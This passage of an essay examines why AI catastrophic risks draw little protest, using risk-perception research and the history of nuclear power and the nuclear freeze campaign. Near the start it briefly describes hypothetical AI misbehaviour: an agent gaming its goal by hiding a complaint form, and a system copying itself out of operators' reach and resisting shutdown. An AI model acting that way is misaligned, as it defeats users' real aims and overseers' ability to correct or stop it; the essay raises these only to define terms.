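# Why diffuse and hard-to-picture AI risks rarely mobilise the public

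## How researchers explain public concern about hazards

The public's response to hazards, meaning things or activities that can cause harm, only loosely matches the harm they do. Cars kill and injure many more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe. Some substances kill thousands of people a year and attract almost no attention. Since the 1970s, psychologists, geographers and sociologists have tried to explain this mismatch, mostly by asking people to rate hazards and tracing how news of them spreads.

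Artificial intelligence (AI) presents the same puzzle. By autumn 2026 most Americans told pollsters they were worried that AI could threaten humanity, but protests about that danger drew between a few dozen and about a thousand people. The question is why so few worried people take action.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. For example, a company might train an AI agent to reduce customer complaints, and the agent might learn to hide the complaint form. Complaints would fall, but customers would be no happier.

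Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct AI systems. It could happen suddenly, if a system copies itself to computers its operators cannot reach and keeps running after they try to shut it down. It could also happen gradually. A finance ministry might let an AI system draft the budget, then choose among the drafts, and eventually negotiate with other ministries' systems. Each step saves time and nobody objects. After twenty years, no official knows how to do the work, and switching the system off, though still possible, would stop pension payments. Misalignment could lead to either form, but the gradual form can happen without it, because people can become unable to take back decisions even from systems that do exactly as they ask. The gradual form also happens on no particular date, so it fits poorly into research that deals largely with accidents.

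### Rating hazards: the psychometric approach

The psychometric approach measures public feeling about hazards with numerical scales. It began with *How safe is safe enough* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which asked 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, skiing, pesticides, handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses.

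Some participants ranked the 30 items by their benefit to society and others by the risk of dying from them. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable at its present level, and if not, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Last, everyone rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics:

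- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people who face the risk understand it
- how well science understands it
- whether personal skill or care can avert the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or feel a gut-level dread
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

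The nine ratings overlap. Items that people rate as new, for instance, they also tend to rate as poorly understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method for reducing such overlapping measurements to a few underlying quantities, the factors. With two factors, U and D, the method looks for numbers that make this approximation as close as possible for every hazard and every scale:

rating of the hazard on the scale ≈ a × (the hazard's score on U) + b × (the hazard's score on D)

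Here a and b are the scale's "loadings". When the factors are uncorrelated, a loading is the correlation between the scale and the factor, and its square is the share of the scale's variation that the factor accounts for.

In the 1978 study, two factors accounted for most of the variation in the ratings, the first for 59% and the second for 21%. The researchers later named them dread risk and unknown risk, the names now in common use. Dread risk is the degree to which people feel that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. Unknown risk is the degree to which they feel that it is new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. The factors were less distinct in the 1978 data than these names suggest, because the gut-dread and catastrophe scales each loaded on both.

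Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987) mapped 81 hazards on the two factors, with dread on the horizontal axis and unknown risk on the vertical. Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology were high on both and fell in the top right corner. Bicycles and alcohol fell at the bottom left. Microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not frightening, and handguns were the reverse. Dread mattered most for politics. The more dread a hazard evoked, the more people wanted its risks reduced and wanted strict regulation to do it.

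Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the 1978 study with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording. They recruited 83 Americans online in August 2013 and kept the 75 who passed attention checks. People's ranking of the risks had changed little in 35 years (a rank correlation of 0.83), and two factors again explained most of the variation in ratings. The table gives the average ratings for nuclear power and motor vehicles, and each scale's loadings on the two factors.

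| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Loading on unknown risk | Loading on dread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Known to unknown, for those who face it | 3.59 | 2.14 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.47 | 2.15 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
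| New to old | 3.73 | 5.70 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| Chronic to catastrophic | 5.97 | 4.10 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Calm to dread | 5.28 | 2.56 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Not fatal to fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

Unknown risk accounts for 47% of the variation across the nine scales, calculated from its loadings. Dread accounts for another 37%, much more than the second factor did in 1978. Nuclear power was an outlier on both factors in 1978. It was still near the top on dread in the newer study, but had dropped to tenth of the 30 items on unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber treat such shifts as rough because their study had 75 participants and the original had 76.

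One of their results complicates the usual reading of Slovic's map. When they used the two factors to predict how risky people thought each item was, dread raised the prediction and unknown risk lowered it by about the same amount. The items that seemed most dangerous were dreaded and well understood. The choice of items may partly explain this, since handguns and smoking are both familiar and deadly, while food colouring is neither. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that hazards alarm people because they are new and mysterious.

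The two-factor structure is also less stable than textbook accounts imply. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied the nine measures to Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, gut dread and fatality always grouped together, as did the two measures of ignorance. But for two of the four hazards, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. People can evidently feel that something is beyond their control and imposed on them without dreading it, and that may be how many people regard AI.

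### Where AI falls

The largest set of ratings that includes AI comes from *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024), which covers 1,004 sources of risk. About 1,500 people rated how risky the items were, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine scales. One dominant component, close to dread, correlated strongly with perceived risk (0.82). Novelty and lack of knowledge were related to this component at least as much as to the second, so the usual two-component pattern held only partly across so many hazards. The nine scales together still accounted for about 82% of the variation in perceived risk. Adding data on the words people produce in response to a cue word raised that to 91%, so what comes to mind when people hear a hazard's name provides information that the nine scales miss.

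Hussain and colleagues finished collecting these ratings on 10 October 2022, some weeks before the public launch of ChatGPT, so few of the people who rated AI among the 1,004 had knowingly talked to it. Later surveys have asked different questions. Chapman University's (2024) survey of American fears found that 46.8% feared AI replacing people in the workforce, about the same as global warming (47.7%) and a little more than a nuclear accident (42.7%). That question was about jobs, though, and did not directly measure fear of losing control of the machines.

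In *Misalignments in AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 possible developments, ranging from AI that creates many jobs to AI that considers humans a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The public expected more risk and less benefit than the experts did. Yet risk had only half as much influence as benefit on the public's overall ratings, and a third as much on the experts'. Even people who see danger in AI seem to judge it mainly by its usefulness.

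None of these studies measures dread of loss of control over AI on the 1978 scales, but its characteristics suggest that it belongs roughly in the top right corner of Slovic's map, beside reactor accidents. It is uncontrollable by definition, its worst case is catastrophic and fatal, hardly anyone has volunteered for it, it is new, its effects lie in the future, and scientists disagree about it. But the dread scale measures gut reactions, which a definition cannot produce, and a person may agree that an outcome would kill everybody and still feel very little about it.

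### How concern grows or shrinks on the way

Ratings describe what people feel at one moment, but not how the feeling came about or why an accident that hurt nobody can transform an industry. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework to explain both. They borrowed the idea of amplification from communications engineering, where each transmitter strengthens some parts of an incoming signal, weakens others and passes on the result. They use the word for both raising and lowering public concern relative to expert estimates of the harm, though it is clearer to call only the raising amplification and the lowering attenuation. Kasperson and colleagues treat the expert estimate as a baseline, not as the true risk that the public distorts.

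The process runs roughly as follows.

1. Something happens. The event may be an accident, but it may equally be a discovery of pollution or a report of exposure.
2. News of it passes through channels, which include the press and also conversations among friends and co-workers. Scientists, regulators, journalists, campaigners and opinion leaders act as "stations" that select, colour and pass on the news. Sheer volume of coverage, open dispute among experts, dramatic presentation and loaded symbols all tend to raise concern.
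3. People interpret what they hear. They use mental short cuts, take a lead from the groups they belong to, and ask what the event portends.
4. They change their behaviour. They stop buying a product, avoid a place, protest or put pressure on politicians.
5. The behaviour has consequences of its own, such as lost sales, new regulation, higher insurance costs and distrust of similar technologies. People notice those too, and the process can start again further out.

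In the 1980s, for example, Switzerland recalled 200 tons of its Vacherin Mont d'Or because of bacterial contamination and had it burned. French makers of the same cheese at first welcomed their rivals' trouble. Then worldwide consumption fell by more than a quarter, regardless of who had made the cheese. Buyers apparently blamed Vacherin in general rather than the Swiss product, so French firms with clean dairies lost sales too.

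The third step introduces signal events, the idea that matters most for AI. A signal event is an accident or disclosure that people read as a sign of worse to come, however much harm it did itself. A minor accident at a reactor or genetics laboratory can cause great alarm if people conclude that nobody understands or controls the system, while a train crash that kills many people may cause little wider disturbance because everyone thinks they understand trains. Signal events need not be physical, and Kasperson and colleagues include the resignation of a regulator or company official on grounds of conscience, which may lead the public to infer that managers are hiding something.

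The stations can distort the news before it reaches the public. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the fumigant ethylene dibromide amid intense worry about contaminated food and groundwater. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and water, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. Journalists and politicians therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water, but not from the air.

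Kasperson and colleagues called their scheme "fledgling" and left open whether it could ever predict which hazards would cause controversy. Its main weakness is still that it can fit almost any outcome after the fact. It is most useful as a list of possible causes to check when the public response seems too large or too small.

### Radon, a hazard that alarms few

Radon is a colourless, odourless radioactive gas that seeps out of rock and soil and collects in houses. The US Environmental Protection Agency attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States to it, some 2,900 of them among people who never smoked. An airliner with about 170 people aboard would have to crash every three days to kill as many. Kasperson and colleagues named indoor radon as a case of attenuation, along with smoking and driving without a seat belt. They contrasted these with the 1979 accident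 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose radiation was likely to kill no one.

Their sequence helps show where public concern about radon is lost. The deaths come one at a time, decades after exposure, and doctors cannot tell a lung cancer caused by radon from any other, so there is seldom an event to report. The 21,000 deaths are a statistical estimate, so newspapers cannot name the victims. When people do hear of radon, its symbolic associations reduce alarm, because the gas is natural and the exposure happens at home. Nobody put it there, so people have nobody to be angry with. Householders can test for it cheaply and install a fan, so it is treated more as a household chore than as a public cause. Some owners may also prefer not to know, since a high reading could make the house harder to sell.

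Radon once had something like a signal event. In December 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at the Limerick nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, set off the plant's radiation alarms on his way in to work. The source was radon in his house, at several hundred times the level at which the authorities now advise people to act. The story made the news and officials took it up, but no anti-radon movement followed, and such a movement would have had no obvious target.

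### Four outcomes that people confuse

"Public response" can mean four different things, and a hazard may produce one without the others. Concern means that people say they are worried about the hazard when asked. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the problems people name or vote on. Mobilisation is collective action that requires some sacrifice, such as protesting, organising, petitioning, boycotting or voting on the issue. Policy response is what governments and firms do about the hazard, with or without public pressure.

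Of the four, concern takes the least effort to express, because people only have to answer a survey question, and it predicts the others less well than one would expect. It is even uncertain whether judging something dangerous leads people to want it made safer. In a 1978 study, the riskier an item seemed, the more people wanted its risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. In 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber found correlations of only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Their participants rated handguns the riskiest of all 30 items but, on average, wanted that risk left at about its present level. This result is limited evidence, because the average may hide disagreement between people who wanted far fewer gun deaths and people who would accept more risk. The same participants also wanted skiing to be twelve times safer and nuclear power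 only two and a half times safer, which suggests a good deal of noise in the answers.

Many worries lack political salience. Someone may be sincerely worried about AI and still vote on rents, and a pollster who asks only about AI will not find that out. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on AI campaigning, argues that mobilising people around everyday harms would make AI more salient in politics, which would create "policy demand" for structural measures. Laws can also pass without public mobilisation. In 1988, the US Congress passed a law on indoor radon because of what officials and scientists told it, without mass protests.

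### Eight features to check

The two frameworks, along with common sense about what a political campaign needs, suggest eight observable features that may determine how far a hazard gets through those four outcomes. The features are not independent, since a single accident may give a hazard several at once.

1. Dread. People feel the hazard to be uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed on them. The test is what they report feeling, since a hazard's worst case can be terrible without frightening anyone.

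2. Novelty. A new hazard has no long record of safe use to calm people down. Slovic's map would lead one to expect more alarm from it, and Fox-Glassman and Weber's result less, so the direction of the effect is open.

3. A shared image. The hazard's name calls up much the same picture in most people's minds, as nuclear energy calls up a mushroom cloud. The gain that Hussain and colleagues got from word associations is indirect evidence that such pictures count.

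4. Nearness in time and place. The harm falls, or seems about to fall, on people like oneself, in one's own town, within a few years.

5. An identifiable culprit. Some company, ministry or person caused the hazard and could have done otherwise. Kasperson and colleagues note that the wider effects of an event often depend less on deaths and injuries than on things like whether people can assign blame. Radon fails here most plainly.

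6. A signal event. There is a datable accident or disclosure, and people took it to mean that worse was coming. An event that only specialists read in that way does not count.

7. An affordable demand. Campaigners can name something specific that an authority has the power to grant, at a price the public will bear. Neither framework says much about this, because both are about how people perceive and react to a hazard, and a demand also depends on what it would cost to give the thing up. People who get great benefit from a technology will find most demands expensive.

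8. Organisations ready to carry it. Unions, churches, environmental groups or professional bodies already have members, money and some practice in protest, and they adopt the issue as their own. Kasperson and colleagues list activist organisations among the stations that amplify a risk. Such groups do more than pass on alarm, however: they book the coaches, and they are still there when the news has moved on.

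## Nuclear power: high dread, accidents and local opposition

Nuclear power, which scored 5.28 out of 7 for dread in the 2013 ratings, is the standard example of a hazard that people fear more than its record seems to justify. The research site Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including deaths from the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents. (A terawatt-hour would supply about 100,000 American homes for a year.) It estimates about 25 deaths for coal and 3 for gas, mostly from air pollution. Scientists still dispute Chernobyl's eventual toll, but even a nuclear death rate ten times higher would be far below coal's.

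A death rate averages in all the years when nothing goes wrong, whereas people rating their dread are probably thinking of a reactor's worst day. They could not see or smell the radiation that day, and would have to trust officials to tell them whether it had reached them. Most people had also first heard of atomic energy through the bombing of Hiroshima.

### Siting fights before the famous accidents

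Serious nuclear accidents had happened by the 1970s without starting a protest movement. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) lists major leaks at the Windscale plant in Britain, the contamination of a huge area in the Russian Urals and a partial meltdown in the United States. Few people heard of them at the time. The mass protests of the 1970s began in response to plans to build reactors in particular places.

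In February 1975 farmers, winegrowers and students occupied the building site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a German village near the French border. Many of them feared that steam from the cooling towers would spoil the vines. Police cleared the site, and a crowd of more than 20,000 took it back within days. French activists, who were more experienced at the time, joined in. The campaigners eventually won, and the plant was never built.

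The Clamshell Alliance used the same tactic against a reactor planned at Seabrook, New Hampshire. According to a participant's account in Waging Nonviolence (2024), police arrested 18 people there in 1976 and more than 1,400 the following spring, and a legal rally in 1978 drew some 18,000. The alliance later split over tactics. Downey (1986), in *Ideology and the Clamshell Identity*, traces the split to the group's egalitarian identity, which shaped its original tactics and every attempt to change them. The reactor opened in 1990.

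Campaigners had an advantage because people judged nearby reactors quite differently from reactors in general. In October 1978, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants still outnumbered opponents by two to one. But in the same month, according to Resources for the Future's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island*, the pollster Harris found 56% against a plant in their own community and 35% for it, the first strong majority against. In November 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of less than one percentage point never to switch on a reactor that their government had already built at Zwentendorf. These polls and the vote all came before the Three Mile Island accident, which people usually credit with turning the public against nuclear power.

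### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Operators misread their gauges, and part of the reactor core melted. Retro Report's *Nuclear Meltdowns Raised Fears, but Growing Energy Needs May Outweigh Them* recounts that some 140,000 people fled, and that engineers did not learn half the fuel had melted until they opened the reactor five years later. Very little radiation escaped. Physics World's *Lessons from Three Mile Island* puts the release of radioactive iodine at about 15 curies (a unit of radioactivity), compared with about 40 million at Chernobyl.

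Existing groups organised protests within days. The Clamshell Alliance brought 2,500 people to Boston Common on two days' notice, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Boston Nuclear Fallout*. The Dickinsonian reported that about 7,000 people gathered in San Francisco on 7 April to protest against Diablo Canyon, a plant on the Californian coast near an earthquake fault. In September more than 200,000 people attended a rally in New York.

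Opinion moved much less than these crowds suggest. People did see the accident as a sign of worse to come. In three national polls, between 50% and 75% rejected the idea that it was a freak occurrence, and about half the people polled around Washington thought a much worse accident was at least somewhat likely. But support for nuclear power partly recovered. In the Harris polls collected by Resources for the Future, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident, 1 point just after it and 19 points by August. The lead disappeared for a time in the autumn, around the report of the presidential commission on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980. The share calling nuclear plants "not so safe" rose by only two points. Opposition to a local plant also hardly changed, since most of the shift against local plants had come before the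 accident.

Demand for regulation rose more sharply. Gallup found that 66% of Americans wanted nuclear operations cut back until stricter rules were in place, up from 40% in 1976, though this fell to 55% by 1980. The effect was even shorter-lived abroad. Renn reports in *Public responses to Chernobyl* that support for nuclear power in Germany, France, Britain and most of Scandinavia returned to its old level or rose above it within a year, helped in Germany by the oil crisis that followed the Iranian revolution. Support stayed lower in Italy and Spain, where many people had not yet formed a view. Renn's explanation is that committing to an opinion inoculates people against later bad news.

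*Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on AI policy, uses the accident to suggest what might follow if an AI system visibly did significant but not catastrophic damage. It argues that the public became much more concerned about safety and successfully demanded regulation, though it notes that this is a single case. The polls confirm the demand for regulation but do not show a lasting collapse in support for nuclear power. The protests also drew on several years of earlier organising.

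### What organisations added to fear

The towns around the Three Mile Island plant gave sociologists an unusually good test of resource mobilisation theory. As McAdam, McCarthy and Zald set it out in *Social Movements*, the theory holds that discontent is fairly constant and that movements grow when money, staff and organisation become available. Around Harrisburg, discontent rose suddenly. The sociologist Edward Walsh found that protest in the area increased strongly after the accident, which counts against the theory in its simplest form, although it also mattered how far people had organised beforehand. One group, Three Mile Island Alert (2001), dates its founding to 1977, two years before the accident.

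Few of the people frightened by the accident joined organised opposition. In *Social Movement Involvement in the Wake of a Nuclear Accident*, Walsh and Warland (1983) studied the dispute over restarting the plant's undamaged reactor, on which only 5% of residents had no opinion. About 87% of opponents and 98% of supporters did not belong to any organised effort on their side. The economist Mansur Olson had argued that people leave such work to others because they will share the benefit anyway, but this explained only about a quarter of the non-participants. Slightly more said they did not know the groups existed, which was the most common reason. Those who did join were more liberal, more active in politics and more likely to have opposed nuclear power before the accident, and they knew more people outside the area.

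So fear made many people sympathetic, and their contacts and politics determined which of them acted. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988), in *Differential Paths to Political Activism*, compared four of the local protest groups and found two paths to activism. In two larger communities, many activists had protested before and recruited their friends. In the other two, people with little in common except the grievance formed new alliances. Both paths worked, and two years later the groups still differed in their networks and ideas.

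Some of the new groups had modest resources. The Susquehanna Valley Alliance, for example, set up its office in the basement of a Quaker meeting house in Lancaster, as Friends Journal describes. According to Dickinson College's *Public Interest Resource Center Collection*, the main groups later formed a joint centre, to which each contributed money and staff so that lawsuits and protests would not overlap. Despite these efforts, the undamaged reactor restarted in 1985. TMI-Alert's *Three Mile Island's Flawed Poll* (2009) reports that over 67% of voters in three counties had opposed the restart in a non-binding referendum in May 1982. Residents who stayed seem to have adapted, even though they still believed in the danger. Prince-Embury and Rooney (1995), in *Psychological adaptation of residents following restart of Three Mile Island*, found that these residents' psychological symptoms decreased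 between 1985 and 1989, while their fear of cancer grew and their faith in experts declined.

### Chernobyl and four neighbouring countries

The reactor explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 spread fallout over much of Europe. Renn, writing about a year later, reported 31 immediate deaths, 130,000 people evacuated and an added cancer risk below 0.01% in most places. Support for West Germany's nuclear programme fell from 52% in 1982 to 29% shortly after the accident, then recovered by nearly ten points within a year. In Britain, the share wanting more nuclear power fell from 34% in March 1986 to 18% in May. In June, Gallup found that 73% of Americans opposed a plant in their own area, up from 60% in 1979.

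The change in opinion after Chernobyl lasted longer than the one after Three Mile Island. Rosa, in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, argues that Three Mile Island made Americans ambivalent and that Chernobyl turned this ambivalence into settled opposition. In March 1999, 60% of Americans still opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour. A Dutch study, *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, surveyed the same people two months before the accident and three times after it. Their attitudes turned against nuclear power, softened within six months, and by the end of 1987 were more anti-nuclear than in any earlier round.

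Those attitudes led to almost no protest in the Netherlands. Koopmans and Duyvendak used Chernobyl to test whether a shared grievance produces similar protest in different countries, counting the protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries. Germany had a surge of mass demonstrations, blockades and sabotage of power lines. Switzerland had a few large demonstrations. In France the number of protests rose slightly but attendance did not, and the few Dutch rallies drew a few dozen people each. Average fallout differed between the countries, but not enough to explain the differences in protest, since there were radioactive hot spots all over Europe.

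The differences fit each country's politics better. When the cloud arrived, German campaigners were already fighting a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and had drawn 80,000 people to a demonstration less than a month earlier. The main opposition party was already against the plant. State and local governments ignored the federal government's reassurances and closed playgrounds and swimming pools. The Dutch government, facing an election, quickly postponed its decision on two new reactors, which left campaigners with nothing urgent to stop. In France all the major parties supported nuclear power, and officials in Strasbourg declared lettuces harmless while Germans across the Rhine were leaving theirs in the ground.

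Koopmans and Duyvendak go further and argue that public opinion followed policy more than it led it. The table compares their opinion data with the nuclear plans of eight countries. The margin is the percentage who found the risks of nuclear power unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile. The Swiss margins come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| Country | Margin against, 1978 | Margin against, 1987 | Nuclear share of electricity planned in 1974 | Actual share, 1988 |
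|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 | −3 | 68% | 70% |
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 50% | 66% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 44% | 37% |
| West Germany | 11 | 19 | 47% | 34% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 43% | 19% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 43% | 5% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 43% | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 23% | 0% |

In 1978 the French were more hostile to nuclear power than the Italians or the Danes, but by 1987 the order had reversed. One explanation is that people who saw no chance of stopping the reactors came to accept them, while people whose governments had dropped nuclear power took that as proof that it was a bad idea. A report by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2019) is consistent with this, since it found more public support in countries that already had nuclear power. Italy fits this explanation badly, because opinion there had already turned by the time a referendum in November 1987 led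 to the closure of the country's reactors. Chernobyl is the simpler explanation for Italy, which Renn counts among the countries most affected by the fallout.

Total attendance at anti-nuclear protests between 1975 and 1989 was 26,000 per million inhabitants in Germany and 24,000 in Switzerland, where campaigners had won some fights and lost others. It was 15,000 in the Netherlands, where they had stopped most new building, and 9,000 in France, where they had lost. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that partial success sustains protest best, because people need some evidence that it works and something left to fight for. Protest against American companies followed a similar pattern between 1960 and 1995, increasing after a firm cancelled a planned reactor and declining after it decided to finish one.

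### Fukushima in Japan, Germany and France

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. The Japanese government has attributed one death to the radiation and more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its after-effects. Soon afterwards, a WIN-Gallup International poll in more than 40 countries asked people for their current view of nuclear power and the view they had held before the accident. In Japan, support fell from 62% to 39%. The 62% figure may be inaccurate because it relies on memory, and in the Dutch study people's reports of how their attitudes had changed matched the real changes only weakly. In the United States, 57% favoured nuclear energy both just before the accident and a year later.

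Across the countries polled after the Fukushima accident, support for nuclear power fell more in those farther from Japan and less in those that got more of their electricity from reactors.

Germany's response was the most drastic. Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of the country's reactors only in autumn 2010, but within days of the accident it ordered the oldest ones to shut. On 26 March some 250,000 people marched in German cities, and an election the next day in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, led to the country's first Green state premier. By then, many of those who governed Germany had grown up with the protest movement. That summer parliament voted to close all the reactors by the end of 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023.

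France kept its reactors. A 2015 law set a target of cutting their share of electricity to 50%, but parliament abandoned the target in 2023, a year after President Emmanuel Macron announced six new reactors.

In Japan, where the accident happened, policy ended up between the two. All 54 reactors were offline by May 2012, and that summer tens of thousands of people protested outside the prime minister's office. In December voters nevertheless returned the pro-nuclear Liberal Democratic Party to power. The party wanted to restart the reactors, but each one had to pass a new safety review and needed the consent of local leaders, and some also faced lawsuits. By the end of 2025 only 14 had restarted. Polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* did not find a majority for restarts until early 2023, so the change in Japanese opinion lasted about twelve years, much longer than the national protests.

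### The recovery of support in the 2020s

American opinion has since swung back. Support for nuclear energy rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in March 2025, one point below the record, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports a similar rise in support for more plants, from 43% to about six in ten. In March 2026 a record 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, according to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026). The highest recent figure, 77% in favour in May 2026, comes from Bisconti Research (2026), a pollster with links to the industry. Local opposition has weakened, but 53% still opposed a plant in their area in 2026, down from 63% in 2005.

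Observers usually attribute the rise in support for nuclear power to energy prices, climate change and fading memories of accidents. Prices explain part of it. Gallup links the low point of 2016 to cheap oil and gas and the later rise to inflation. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* makes a similar argument about the 1980s, when American support for new plants did not fall until three years after Three Mile Island, once the energy crisis was over. However, the share of Americans who worry a great deal about energy fell from 47% in 2022 to 35% in 2025 while support for nuclear power kept rising. Technology companies' plans to power AI data centres with reactors may have sustained the sense that more energy is needed, though nobody seems to have tested that.

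Concern about the climate could explain why the share of Democrats who want more emphasis on nuclear power rose by ten points between 2021 and 2026. It explains the overall rise in support less well, because Republicans and independents drove the gains between 2023 and 2025, and most Republicans also want more oil and gas. In 1999, 55% of respondents rejected nuclear power even when pollsters presented it as a remedy for climate change.

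In 2026, 59% of people aged 55 and over opposed a local plant, compared with 47% of those under 35. Older people's memories of the accidents could explain this difference, but the gap between women (67%) and men (38%) was more than twice as large. Memory also cannot easily explain why support fell from 62% in 2010 to 44% in 2016, since support did not change in the first year after Fukushima. The sense that the country needs the electricity probably explains more of the change in support than any change in fear. ecoAmerica's *American Climate Perspectives Survey 2025, Vol. V* (2025) found that majorities still worried about health, safety and waste even as support rose.

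### Whether cost stopped the reactors

Many economists would say that public fear had little to do with the industry's decline, because reactors cost too much. The timing in the United States supports this view. Rosa notes that no American utility had ordered a reactor since 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident. Growth in electricity demand had slowed after the 1973 oil shock, interest rates had risen, and utilities were already cancelling orders. In Britain, too, most delays came from problems inside the industry, and the anti-nuclear movement was weak. More recently, two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024, cost more than twice their original budget and ran seven years late, even though no mass movement opposed them.

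Cost and fear are hard to separate completely, because stricter rules and longer licensing disputes after 1979 made plants under construction slower and more expensive to finish. But cost cannot explain why Austria left a finished reactor idle or why Germany closed working ones, since the owners had already spent most of the money. Fear that campaigners could turn into votes explains those decisions much better. In the United States, fear probably hastened the decline of nuclear power without causing it.

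### The eight features and the four outcomes

Nuclear power had nearly all of the features that might move the public, though not all at the same time.

| Feature | Nuclear power |
|---|---|
| Dread | Very high throughout, despite the low death rate |
| Novelty | High in the 1970s and lower since, while local opposition persisted |
| Shared image | Strong: the mushroom cloud, the cooling tower and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident that opened twelve days before Three Mile Island |
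| Nearness | Decisive in siting fights, but no guide to how opinion moved after Fukushima |
| Identifiable culprit | Clear: most Americans polled in 1979 accused the plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, of concealing the danger |
| Signal event | Three of them, with effects lasting from under a year to more than a decade |
| Affordable demand | Yes, when it was to stop one plant that nobody depended on yet; only 15–20% of Americans wanted every plant shut after Three Mile Island |
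| Organisations | Present before each major protest wave, and weak in France and the Netherlands when Chernobyl happened |

Concern, salience, mobilisation and policy varied separately. Concern was widespread in every country with a nuclear programme, including France, where only 13% of people polled after Three Mile Island thought their country was immune from such an accident, according to Resources for the Future's *The Accident Heard Around the World*. Salience rose after accidents and fell as they receded, and energy shortages could also lower it by making reactors look necessary. Mobilisation required a particular plant to oppose and people already organised to oppose it. Policy ranged from closure in Germany to expansion in France, and depended heavily on whether a major party, a court or a local government was willing to oppose nuclear power.

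## The nuclear weapons freeze: an extinction risk that drew mass protest

In the early 1980s, fear of nuclear war produced some of the largest demonstrations that America and Western Europe had seen. Opponents of nuclear power could occupy a building site or vote against a local plant, but the threat of nuclear war had no particular location. Such a war had never happened on the scale protesters feared, and it might kill nearly everybody. The protests are evidence that a prospect like this can move the public, which some AI campaigners doubt. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues, from psychological research, that people reminded of their own death tend to play down or reject the message.

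### From a proposal to the Central Park rally

Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher, thought the peace groups of the late 1970s needed a common and attainable goal. Several wanted the United States alone to stop making nuclear weapons. In December 1979 she urged them to ask both superpowers to stop, which she thought most Americans would support. Forsberg's institute and three peace organisations published her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* in April 1980. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The two arsenals were roughly equal, so neither side would lose by stopping, and reductions could follow.

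In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Wittner describes a plan to win over peace groups first, then larger interest groups, then the general public, and only then to enter elections. Supporters in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot earlier than planned, in November 1980. It won in 59 of 62 towns on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency with a promise to spend more on the military.

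The campaign's leaders tried to keep it respectable. They turned down offices offered by East Coast peace groups and set up in St Louis, in the middle of the country. Supporters took freeze resolutions to town meetings and to organisations they already belonged to. In March 1982, 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont voted for the freeze. The Catholic Church, most large Protestant denominations, the AFL-CIO trade union federation and national associations of nurses and school administrators also endorsed it. Many of these organisations had never taken a position on defence before.

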